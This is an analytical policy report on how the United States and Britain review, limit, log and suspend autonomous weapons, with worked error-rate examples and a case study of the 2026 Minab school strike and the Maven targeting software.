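The exemption for defensive weapons deserves more doubt than it usually gets. It assumes that these weapons are familiar and low-risk, which the Patriot's record only partly supports. A Patriot battery that defends a staffed base in automatic mode fits the exemption, because materiel in military usage includes aircraft, with or without a crew. Yet Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Those accidents predate the directive, and review by three senior officials might not have caught the overly broad classification criteria. Still, a better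 rule might exempt defensive weapons from review before development, when speed matters most, but require it before fielding.

### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The order is one paragraph of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies.

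The memorandum could lead to either looser or tighter rules. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a military service could describe the senior reviews as such barriers. It also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A strict reading would rule out a drone that nobody can contact after launch, but "as needed" allows a looser reading.

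Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days left enough time to analyse the dangers to American troops. In a letter to the Pentagon, he asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause an incident, so that the host country would restrict American access to bases or airspace.

The deadline passed on 3 September, and as of early December no new version appeared to be public. The update may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without publishing it, as it did with its revised targeting doctrine in April. The memorandum also separately ordered a classified annex. Congress would probably learn of any change to the directive first, because the 2024 defence act requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days.

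An annual review makes sense for technology that changes this fast. But the directive is department policy, and the secretary, who is pressing for faster fielding, can rewrite it without a vote. Supporters of legislation see this as a strong reason to put the reviews into law.

### The Coons–Reed bill

In June, Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would make it national policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, subject to rigorous human oversight.

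The bill sorts autonomous weapons into two levels. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to life if they fail, while Level 2 weapons pose a moderate or high risk. The bill calls these "levels of human judgment", which is confusing because they describe danger rather than what a person does. The levels also have little effect, because the same reviews apply to both. A Level 2 drone would face no extra test or signature under the bill's terms.

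The reviews closely follow the directive's, but the first would come earlier for some weapons, before prototyping. Both reviews would also cover many AI systems that are not weapons, including some targeting software that the directive leaves out. But only the under secretary for research and engineering would have to verify the weapon, consulting the vice chairman before fielding. The under secretary for policy, whose office has less stake in the technology's success, would lose the power to refuse approval.

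Each weapon would have to be verified again every three years. This is probably the bill's best idea, because an approval given in 2027 for use against one enemy's vehicles and decoys may be unreliable by 2030, even if the weapon hasn't changed. Three years is still a long time for drones that get new software every month, and a "substantially similar" variant would count as verified automatically.

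The bill also has its own waiver, which would let the research under secretary "temporarily" put off the updated legal review if the weapon is used in a real conflict or if there is a compelling national interest. The text allows this "for longer than one year" and sets no maximum. The drafters may have meant "no longer than one year", which would be much safer.

Supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks would be exempt from the bill's reviews, as would mines and unguided munitions. The most unusual exemption is for a weapon that no operator continuously monitors. It works in four steps:

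1. The weapon goes through the bill's reviews.
2. The defense secretary determines that it is safer and more reliable for its intended use than verified alternatives with continuous human supervision.
3. The secretary notifies the congressional defence committees of the intended use.
4. If no committee objects within 30 days, the weapon is exempt.

Without the exemption, the Pentagon would have to "consistently monitor" the weapon and keep a way for people to shut it down. It could do neither with a drone that has no radio link, so one committee's objection could in effect keep such a drone out of service.

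This compromise is sensible in principle. It rightly requires the Pentagon to compare the weapon with a supervised one, and it involves people outside the department. But jamming may tilt the comparison to favor the autonomous weapon, because a supervised drone that loses its link could look unreliable by default. Thirty days is also a short time for committee staff to understand classified test data.

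The objection may not be legally binding either. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by itself, because Congress must pass a law to do so. A single committee's veto looks even weaker. A president might therefore treat an objection as advice, although the Pentagon would have good reason to listen to committees that control its budget.

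### What reached the defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this into its draft of the annual defence policy act, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Republican majority accepted language that largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and would turn the directive's review process into law. The draft would also ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and would set up a repository of incidents.

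The committee took other parts from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. These provisions would require weapons to allow supervision and intervention, give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. The provisions describe human judgment in more detail than the directive does. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), commanders would have to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force.

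The other proposals address different problems. Kelly's U.S. Senate bill covers how people exercise judgment over autonomous weapons. Adam Schiff's U.S. Senate bill sets design and safety rules for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including the limit on what a weapon may attack after losing its link. Schiff's approach is easier to test because engineers can cut the link and see what the weapon does. Representative Don Beyer's much narrower proposal, which had bipartisan support in 2023, would only have stopped AI from launching nuclear weapons. The committee adopted that idea. Beyer's ban would not affect a weapon that searches a town for lorries, but Coons–Reed would require a review of it, and Kelly's bill would require it to support human intervention.

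None of this is law yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing from 17 November, reports that the House passed its version of the defence act by 216 votes to 212 in July. The Senate committee's version stalled the same month, when a motion to begin debate got only 50 of the 60 votes it needed. Staff from the two armed services committees are negotiating a compromise, which could drop or weaken the Senate's rules. The House version separately orders updates to policy on autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

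If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the proposal would probably return.

### Britain's approach

Britain relies less on fixed categories than the United States does. The Ministry of Defence's policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can exercise this control by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits beforehand. Like the American directive, the policy does not require a person to approve each attack.

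The ministry's rules for putting this into practice, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), require its main organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Project teams assess the ethical risks of their system, and riskier projects go to more senior people for a decision.

Under the British approach, a ship's gun with an unpredictable new target-recognition system could get senior attention even though it is defensive and supervised. The American system would exempt the gun because of its category. But the British approach depends heavily on how the first assessors rate the risk, and a project team has a reason to understate its own weapon's risks. The American flowchart is harder to manipulate, because whether an explosive drone searches for its own targets is a more factual question than whether its risks are serious. It would probably work best to combine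 automatic senior review for weapons that search for targets with a risk assessment to catch dangerous weapons in exempt categories.

### What the signatures are worth

Requiring a signature gives a named person a reason to ask questions about a weapon and the power to stop it before it harms anyone. Requiring three signatures makes it harder for one office that favours a weapon to get it approved. If an approved drone later attacks a bus, investigators can ask the signatories what they knew about its target-recognition system and why they accepted the risk. Those who think national controls are enough can fairly point out that no international body offers a safeguard as specific as this.

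The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish its approvals, refusals or waivers, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials often demand changes or approve everything they receive. There are good reasons to keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, but they do not apply to a yearly count of these decisions, which would reveal very little to an enemy.

The officials also depend on what lower-level staff tell them. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, although the directive's second review requires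 monitoring for any autonomous weapon it covers. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The finding is still worrying, because three officials can sign an approval without being well informed.

Pressure to move fast is growing too. In a September memorandum on counter-drone weapons, Hegseth told officials to grant interim or conditional approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, ExecutiveGov reports. A requester who hears nothing for 30 days must notify the secretary's front office. Supervised guns that defend bases are exempt from the senior reviews, so this faster process may be their main approval. Interim approval is a reasonable way to get protection to troops early if it expires and the remaining tests take place.

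Offensive drones are under similar pressure. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. Project Agincourt, a team that reports directly to Hegseth, is setting it up. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations and includes a plan to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. The command's approved mission is to help "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed weapons in large numbers.

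Problems with funding and legislation could delay AUTOWARCOM. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up funds depend on a budget bill that may not pass. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* also reports doubts about support in the defence bill. But according to the memo that Vincent obtained, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

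A single command for drones could improve safety by gathering failure reports from every service and hiring specialists whom a small programme could not afford. But it could also become the most eager buyer of the weapons it is supposed to judge, which is a reason to keep approval decisions with officials outside the command.

The directive may not make clear enough that the new command must submit its autonomous weapons for senior review. It requires this of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies, which normally buy weapons. The new command would also buy weapons if it gets the "service-like authorities" that Hegseth wants. The requirement for approval already applies to the whole Pentagon, but the directive does not assign the new command responsibility for submitting its weapons. The overdue update could fix this by adding the command to the list.

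## Setting limits for each mission

Senior officials approve a weapon for certain kinds of use, but they cannot know where it will search in each attack. So the commander who releases it has to set limits for that attack, within the limits that engineers built into the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues interpret the law as requiring that users have enough control to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and to limit those effects as humanitarian law requires.

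### Seven decisions before release

Suppose a commander wants to send drones against tanks hidden in a wood near a village. The commander must make at least seven decisions, each of which serves a legal duty.

| Decision | Legal duty it serves | Possible order |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Distinction: attack only military objectives | Two models of tank, no lorries |
| Area | Distinction: direct the attack at a specific objective | The wood, not the village |
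| Duration | Precaution: attack only while the assessment of the area still holds | 30 minutes |
| Number of weapons and attacks | Proportionality: keep the total expected harm in bounds | Four drones, one attack each |
| Expected civilian presence | Proportionality: compare expected harm with military advantage | About three civilian vehicles |
| Age of the intelligence | Precaution: do what is feasible to verify the target | Images less than five minutes old at launch |
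| Conditions that end the attack | Precaution: call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Time runs out, navigation fails, or traffic is much heavier than expected |

Some of these limits depend on one another. If the tanks can cross fields at 30 kilometres an hour, they could be anywhere in a circle of about 20 square kilometres five minutes after a sighting, and more than 300 after 20 minutes. A commander with old intelligence must either search a much larger area, with more civilians in it, or search a small one that the tanks have probably left. Intelligence about a building also goes out of date, because people can change what they use the building for.

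GIGA (2026), a German research institute, classifies civilian presence by type of area. Demilitarised zones are the least difficult for an autonomous weapon, front lines are more difficult, and cities are the most difficult. These categories are a reasonable starting point, but a commander needs an estimate for a specific place and time. Some residents usually stay in front-line villages, and an industrial estate in a city may be nearly empty at night.

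Commanders can sometimes reduce the number of civilians in the area instead of just estimating it. Boulanin and colleagues list keeping civilians out for the length of the operation as one possible control. An army defending its own territory can do this by closing a road, but one attacking far behind enemy lines usually can't. Warning civilians to leave would also alert the tank crews it plans to attack.

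The last row of the table is the hardest to put into practice. A supervisor with a working link can watch for signs that the attack has become unlawful. If the drone has no link, the commander has to turn the duty to call off an attack into conditions that the drone can detect by itself, such as a timer running out. Engineers could probably also make the drone count the vehicles it examines and rejects. If the commander expected three civilian vehicles and the drone has rejected 20, the estimate behind the attack was wrong, and the drone should hold its fire. The attack should also end if the target formation scatters, as the tanks do in Just Security's example, unless someone approves a new search.

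### One weapon, many error rates

Suppose a weapon attacks 90% of the tanks it meets and 1% of the civilian vehicles. Its maker could truthfully advertise that it spares 99% of civilian vehicles. If it meets five tanks and 100 civilian vehicles in a two-hour search, the commander should expect it to attack 4.5 tanks and one civilian vehicle on average, so about 18% of its attacks would be on civilian vehicles.

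Now suppose tanks are so rare that the commander can expect only 0.5 of one, meaning there is an even chance that a single tank is in the area. The expected number of correct attacks falls to 0.45. The weapon still meets 100 civilian vehicles and still makes one wrong attack on average, so 69% of its attacks are wrong, although nothing about the weapon has changed. For *T* tanks and *C* civilian vehicles, the calculation is:

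share of attacks that are wrong = 0.01*C* ÷ (0.9*T* + 0.01*C*)

The commander cannot change the 0.9 or the 0.01 on the day, but mission limits can change *T* and *C*. Suppose four of the five tanks are in the wood, where only ten of the 100 civilian vehicles pass. Suppose also that the tanks are parked and the weapon finds them in the first half hour, while civilian traffic arrives at a steady rate for the full two hours.

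| Mission | Tanks | Civilian vehicles | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area, two hours | 5 | 100 | 4.5 | 1 | 18% |
| Same, but tanks are rare | 0.5 | 100 | 0.45 | 1 | 69% |
| Only the wood, two hours | 4 | 10 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 3% |
| Whole area, 30 minutes | 5 | 25 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 5% |
| Only the wood, 30 minutes | 4 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.7% |
| Whole area, two hours, one attack allowed | 5 | 100 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 16% |

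The smaller area helps this much only because the commander knows where the tanks are. If tanks and civilian vehicles were spread evenly, searching half the area would halve the expected number of both wrong and correct attacks, so 18% of attacks would still be wrong. A shorter search would also reduce both without changing that percentage, if the weapon finds tanks at a steady rate.

A cap, by contrast, limits how much damage a bad estimate can do but does little to correct the estimate. If the weapon meets the vehicles in random order, a cap of one attack cuts the expected number of wrong attacks from 1 to about 0.16, but any attack the weapon does make is almost as likely to be wrong as before. A cap matters most late in a successful search. If a commander sends 20 drones after five tanks and five of them destroy the tanks, the other 15 have nothing lawful left to attack.

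Approving missions on a single accuracy figure would treat all six alike. The percentages also leave out much of what a commander has to consider, such as whether a wrong attack would hit an empty van or a full bus, and whether a correct attack on a tank would kill people standing next to it. If fog or an unfamiliar background raised the 1% to 2%, the first mission would make two wrong attacks, 31% of its total.

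### The school in Minab

All these calculations depend on the commander having roughly correct information about the area. Badly wrong information can lead to a strike on a primary school, as it did in the southern Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran.

The strike did not involve an autonomous weapon. Officials say that US forces fired Tomahawk cruise missiles, which flew to a location that people had chosen. Staff had prepared the target list with the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps people find, assess and assign targets. Maven is not an autonomous weapon either, but a commander who sets the area and targets for an autonomous drone may well rely on the same databases.

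Few facts about the strike are firmly established. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by 95.5 WSB, reports that at least one American missile hit the school and that most of the dead were children. In July the agency could not establish how many munitions had struck or compile a full list of the dead. Iranian officials put the toll at more than 150, including around 120 children. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from a neighbouring military compound by 2017, and that the school had play markings on the ground by 2018. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon still had not published its investigation in late November.

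Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, whose account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They describe several failures:

- The main intelligence database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had recorded changes there in 2019, but in a system with no connection to that database.
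- The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, which left little time for checks. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and Maven reduced hours of work on target lists to minutes.
- Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this.
- No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and planners had not involved it.

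Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* also reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the target on its own.

The press accounts are not entirely consistent. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But images that old would date from about 2019 and should have shown walls that were already there in 2017. The images may have been older than reported, or the staff may have seen the walls without recognising a school.

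A UN fact-finding mission gave a partly different account in September. It found that US forces acted on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because those who directed it knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial. The mission also rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), published by the campaigning site Antiwar.com.

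On either account, the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, so better missiles would not have helped. A rule that someone must examine a recent image of every fixed target probably would have, since the play markings had been visible for years. Such a rule looks practical. At 15 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or ten hours for a team of 25 analysts. A ten-hour delay would usually matter little if the target is a building. If planners believed that a senior commander was inside, they had reason to hurry, but a recent image would still have shown them a school playground.

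Human approval alone did not protect the children. In March, Central Command's Admiral Brad Cooper stressed that people still authorise every strike, according to Defence Industry Europe. But approval by several people adds little protection if they all rely on the same wrong database entry. An autonomous weapon could have made the same mistake if its permitted area had been copied from that database. Its camera might have captured children in the yard, but that would have helped only if its designers had built it to detect them and hold fire.

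More software could be part of the solution. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some. Targeting experts quoted by NDTV suggest automatically comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps. This is a good idea because a public map has different errors from the military database. But Larry Lewis, a specialist in military AI and civilian harm, warns that such tools can speed up existing mistakes if nobody properly checks their output, according to AhlulBayt News Agency's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*, an Iranian summary of a Newsweek analysis.

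### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon revised JP 3-60, its doctrine on choosing targets, less than two months after the strike. It has not released the text, so the fullest public account is the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried in June. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) confirms the revision, noting that the Air Force updated its own targeting doctrine to match.

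According to Bloomberg, the doctrine says that people currently initiate actions, and it envisions future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It does not authorise such systems. Around the same time, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons.

The doctrine also warns forces against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use. It has new material on reducing civilian harm. It is unclear whether any of this reflects Minab, and the Joint Staff describes the revision as the result of several years' work. The doctrine says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, which call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them.

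If AI starts initiating attacks, mission limits will matter more than they do now, because a human monitor with a few seconds to object won't have time to reconsider those limits. Bloomberg's account mentions no maximum area or duration for a mission and no rule about how old the intelligence can be.

### What is known about Ukraine

Very little public evidence on mission limits comes from Ukraine, which should be the best source because both sides there use drones with some autonomy every day. Neither army appears to have published rules on how large an area an autonomous drone may search, how long it may search or how many attacks it may make.

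The clearest public case is Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine sent small quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Just Security reports that operators chose the final targets on their screens. If a drone lost its signal, it could still adjust its course, use its camera to identify and prioritise targets, and explode on impact. The operators' choices limited the targets, and attacking military airfields limited the number of civilians nearby. A quadcopter's small battery also limits how long it can search, regardless of its orders. But because people picked the targets, the attack provides little evidence of the limits an army sets when weapons pick their own.

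Less is known about the drones that come closest to full autonomy. Ukraine's Hornets reportedly search an approximate area for military targets. A legal assessment would need the size of that area and the length of the search, but neither is public. Outsiders do not know what limits, if any, crews set for Russia's V2U.

General claims about the war need care for the same reason. GIGA writes that autonomous weapons in Ukraine cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants in cities. That may be true, but its table lists both of the weapons it gives for Ukraine, the Switchblade and the Shahed-136, as having a human in the loop. They offer no direct evidence of how weapons perform when they choose their own targets.

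### Whether tight limits waste the weapon

Many soldiers would object that these limits remove the reason for having an autonomous weapon. Armies want such weapons for places where jamming cuts the link to the operator, targets move and nobody has current information about them. A commander who knows that tanks were in a wood five minutes ago could send artillery or a remotely piloted drone instead. Tanks that escape because the weapon's time limit ran out may go on to kill soldiers and civilians. An enemy who learns the limits can exploit them, for instance by parking tanks just outside the permitted area or beside a school.

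In the worked example, restricting the search to the wood for 30 minutes reduces the expected number of correct attacks by a fifth and the number of wrong ones by more than 97%. Even a commander who cared only about winning might accept these limits, because a drone that blows up a civilian van is no longer available to attack a tank. When tanks are rare and 69% of attacks are wrong, an unlimited search wastes drones as well as endangering civilians.

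The objection is strongest when the commander has no idea where the tanks are. Searching only a tenth of the area would then lose about nine-tenths of the correct attacks without reducing the percentage of attacks that are wrong. Whether a wide search is acceptable depends on who else is there. Over open sea, or on a stretch of front that reconnaissance shows to be empty of civilians, a commander can reasonably allow a large area and a long search. In a populated district, a commander who does not know where the tanks are usually cannot predict what the drones will hit, and so lacks the reasonable certainty that the law requires. It is better there to send reconnaissance first or have an operator approve each target, even though some tanks will get away.

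## Keeping records, monitoring and auditing

If a drone kills civilians, investigators have to find out whether it stayed within the limits of its mission order, which may have confined it to one wood for 30 minutes. They can ask the pilot of a remotely controlled drone what he or she saw, but often nobody sees what an autonomous weapon is about to attack, so they depend mainly on what the weapon and its control station recorded. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a set of recommendations for US national security agencies, calls for audit trails that would let a tribunal re-create an unlawful strike, even though they make AI systems more expensive to build.

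Few rules require such records yet. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), makers of car software must already keep it traceable from end to end, but no equivalent rule covers drones, and one will probably come only in response to an incident.

### What an investigator needs

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) proposes that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously save sensor readings and internal data in a standard format. On an autonomous weapon, the recorder and the control station together would need to save at least this much:

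| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Software version | Had testers and lawyers approved the software that made the attack? |
| Mission settings | Which targets, area, duration and number of attacks did the commander allow? |
| Sensor data | What was in front of the weapon, and where was the weapon? |
| Target scores | How closely did each object match the target profile? |
| Operator's display and commands | What did the operator see, and what did they do about it? |
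| State of the communications link | Could anyone have stopped the attack? |
| Time of each event | In what order did all this happen? |

The scores should include objects the weapon rejected, because a weapon that passed over three tanks and then attacked a bus has a different fault from one that detected only the bus. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly asks developers to log the plans an AI agent rejected. When several agents work together, it makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping their logs consistent. For a swarm, that would be the unit or contractor running the software that assigns targets.

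Most of these records take up little space. If a drone saves 200 bytes of positions, scores and settings ten times a second, a 30-minute flight produces 3.6 megabytes. Video at 2 megabits a second adds about 450 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Processing power is a tighter limit. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on self-driving cars, points out that logging competes with the computer's other tasks, so a fast system may miss details of a fault. An army should therefore decide in advance what the recorder must never drop, such as the images and scores from the last few seconds before an attack.

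Section 1647 of U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Armed Services Committee's draft defence act, would require autonomous weapons to keep records, as far as practicable, of target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions. That would be an advance, but the text does not mention the software version, the state of the link or the timing of events. It also exempts supervised weapons that intercept sudden attacks. Under this section, a future Patriot battery could therefore shoot down a friendly aircraft without having had to keep such records.

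"Decision logic" is hard to record for a neural network, because its scores don't explain how it reached a classification. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that it may not be possible to audit such decisions with much confidence. Investigators can partly work out the reason for a mistake by rerunning the same software on the stored image with parts of it covered. If the system mistook a bus for a tank, and covering the bus's roof rack makes the "tank" score collapse, the rack probably caused the mistake. This works only if the army has kept a copy of every software version it has used.

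### Protecting the records

A unit that fears blame may be tempted to alter its records. The weapon can make changes detectable by including in each log entry a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code computed from its contents. Gubrud and Altmann proposed the same kind of code for checking a treaty. If someone changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next one. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the unit should send the newest hash to an office outside its chain of command immediately after each mission.

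Hashes do not stop a unit from losing an entire log, but stock records can reveal the loss. If a unit received 40 drones and has six left, it should be able to account for the other 34.

A drone that explodes on impact usually destroys its memory, but during the flight it can send short summaries to its control station, or to nearby drones if the main link fails. A memory chip in a small steel case might survive the explosion, but somebody would have to find it, possibly on enemy-held ground.

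Encryption can keep the chip's contents secret if the enemy finds it first. The drone needs only the key that encrypts data. Headquarters keeps the separate key that decrypts it, so nothing on a captured drone can unlock the log. Any device that erases secrets when someone opens the case should leave the encrypted log intact, because erasing it would destroy evidence. Encryption also prevents foreign investigators from reading the data on a drone. Ukraine could examine the object-recognition code in the Zaporizhzhia drone because Russia had left it readable.

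### A minibus outside the wood

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a wood for tanks from 14:00 to 14:30. At 14:21:10 it destroys a minibus on a road 200 metres outside the wood and kills six people. Villagers say the army attacked the road deliberately, the army blames enemy jamming, and the manufacturer says the operator should have stopped the attack.

| Question | Records that settle it | Finding |
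|---|---|---|
| Did the commander send the drone to the road? | Mission settings | No. The boundary followed the edge of the wood |
| Why did it leave the wood? | Position readings | At 14:19 its satellite position jumped 260 metres, but its gyroscopes and accelerometers registered no such movement. False signals had made it calculate that it was still inside |
| Why did it attack a minibus? | Image, target scores, software version | The minibus scored 0.93 as a tank, and the limit for attack was 0.90. The version that passed the tests gives the same image 0.31, but the unit had installed an update two days earlier |
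| Could the operator have stopped it? | Link, commands, times | The link failed at 14:20:40. The operator pressed "abort" at 14:20:58, and the drone never received the command |

All three accounts are wrong or incomplete. Enemy interference put the drone over the road, but the update made it misclassify a minibus as a tank. The designers also need to explain why the drone did not lock its trigger, as it should have, when its sensors gave positions 260 metres apart.

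The finding about the operator depends on the clocks agreeing. If the control station's clock was 20 seconds slow, the link actually failed at 14:21:00 and the operator pressed "abort" at 14:21:18, eight seconds after the impact. The operator, who had seemed to react in time, would then have had a working link until ten seconds before the strike and not used it. The drone's own record of when the link failed would reveal the error. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) recommends common date formats and event categories so that people can match logs from different machines, and a shared clock serves the same purpose.

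If nobody recovers the drone's memory chip, the last 30 seconds of the log are missing, including the image and the score. Investigators could still fly a drone with the updated software past a similar minibus, but the result would be weaker evidence, though useful. Even a complete log would not show whether anyone had told the commander that the update was untested. Investigators need messages, training records and interviews to establish that.

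### When to suspend a weapon

A fielded weapon can become less accurate even if its software doesn't change, for example when the enemy adopts new camouflage, snow falls, or the army sends the weapon to another region. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They add that repeated tuning for one setting can make a model worse in others, including some it was trained on.

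Counting wrong attacks is a slow way to detect a rise in a weapon's error rate. Suppose officials approved a weapon on the basis that no more than 2% of its attacks would be wrong. At a rate of 2%, 100 attacks would include about two wrong ones on average, and chance alone would produce six or more only about 1.5% of the time. Six therefore seems a reasonable threshold for suspending the weapon. But if the true rate had tripled to 6%, this rule would catch the change within 100 attacks only about 56% of the time. The army also needs follow-up images to find out which attacks were wrong, and it may not have them.

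Averages can hide the problem. If 9 of 900 attacks in farmland and 11 of 100 at the edges of towns are wrong, the overall error rate is 2%, but the rate near towns is 11%. Richard and colleagues make the same point about command software, where good overall results can mask severe local instability. They suggest monitoring a system's behaviour as well as its results, by comparing recent behaviour with a baseline from repeated tests. For a drone, a sudden rise in the share of vehicles with borderline scores would be a warning before anyone had died.

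Some changes should lead to suspension without any statistics:

| Change | Immediate response | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| One attack outside the permitted area, time or target list | Suspend that software version in every unit | Engineers find the cause and testers check the repair |
| Wrong attacks reach the limit for one kind of setting | Switch off autonomous attack in that setting | New tests there meet the approved limit |
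| A region, season or decoy that the tests did not cover | Keep autonomous attack off in those conditions | Testers try the weapon in them |
| An update to the recogniser | Keep using the old version | The new version passes the standard tests |
| Logs missing from several flights | Suspend use by that unit | The unit explains the loss and fixes the recorder |

Stopping a weapon should be easier than restarting it. An operator should be able to stop a mission, and a commander should be able to stop their own unit from using the weapon. One named official should have the power to suspend it across all the services, and the officials who approved it should decide when to lift the suspension. Armed forces can suspend equipment on this scale. In December 2023, the US military grounded its entire Osprey fleet for about three months after a crash off Japan killed eight people.

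A missile-defence gun is harder to suspend, because its crew may die without it. For such weapons, it is often better to start by requiring an operator's approval for each engagement or narrowing what the software classifies as a missile.

American rules are vague about who decides. The Senate committee's text requires the service that owns the weapon to provide monitoring, but does not specify who may suspend use. It also gives the Pentagon's testing office work after fielding, although the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* likewise says that buyers must settle, when they acquire a system, who is responsible for monitoring and what evidence should trigger an update. It credits federal purchasing guidance with some useful contract terms,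 such as continued testing on data that resembles real conditions and a way to return to an earlier version.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

The committee's text would set up a central repository of incidents involving autonomous weapons and software that supports lethal targeting. The defense secretary would have to require reports of:

- malfunctions that affect the use of force;
- unintended or anomalous behaviour by a weapon;
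- cases in which a weapon selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if it never attacked;
- failures between people and machines that affect control;
- other safety events that the secretary chooses to include.

The third item is the most valuable, because near misses are more common than disasters and contain much the same information. If a supervisor stops a drone from attacking a minibus, other units with the same software need to know before their own drones encounter one. One problem behind the strike on the school in Minab was that some staff wrongly expected the Maven software to flag stale intelligence. The repository might have captured this misunderstanding if someone had noticed it.

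Under the text, the secretary is to model the repository on aviation safety reporting as far as practicable. The best-known American system grew out of a failure to share information about a near miss. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an approach clearance and their airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

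Since 1976, pilots have been able to report such mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days, but accidents and crimes get no such protection.

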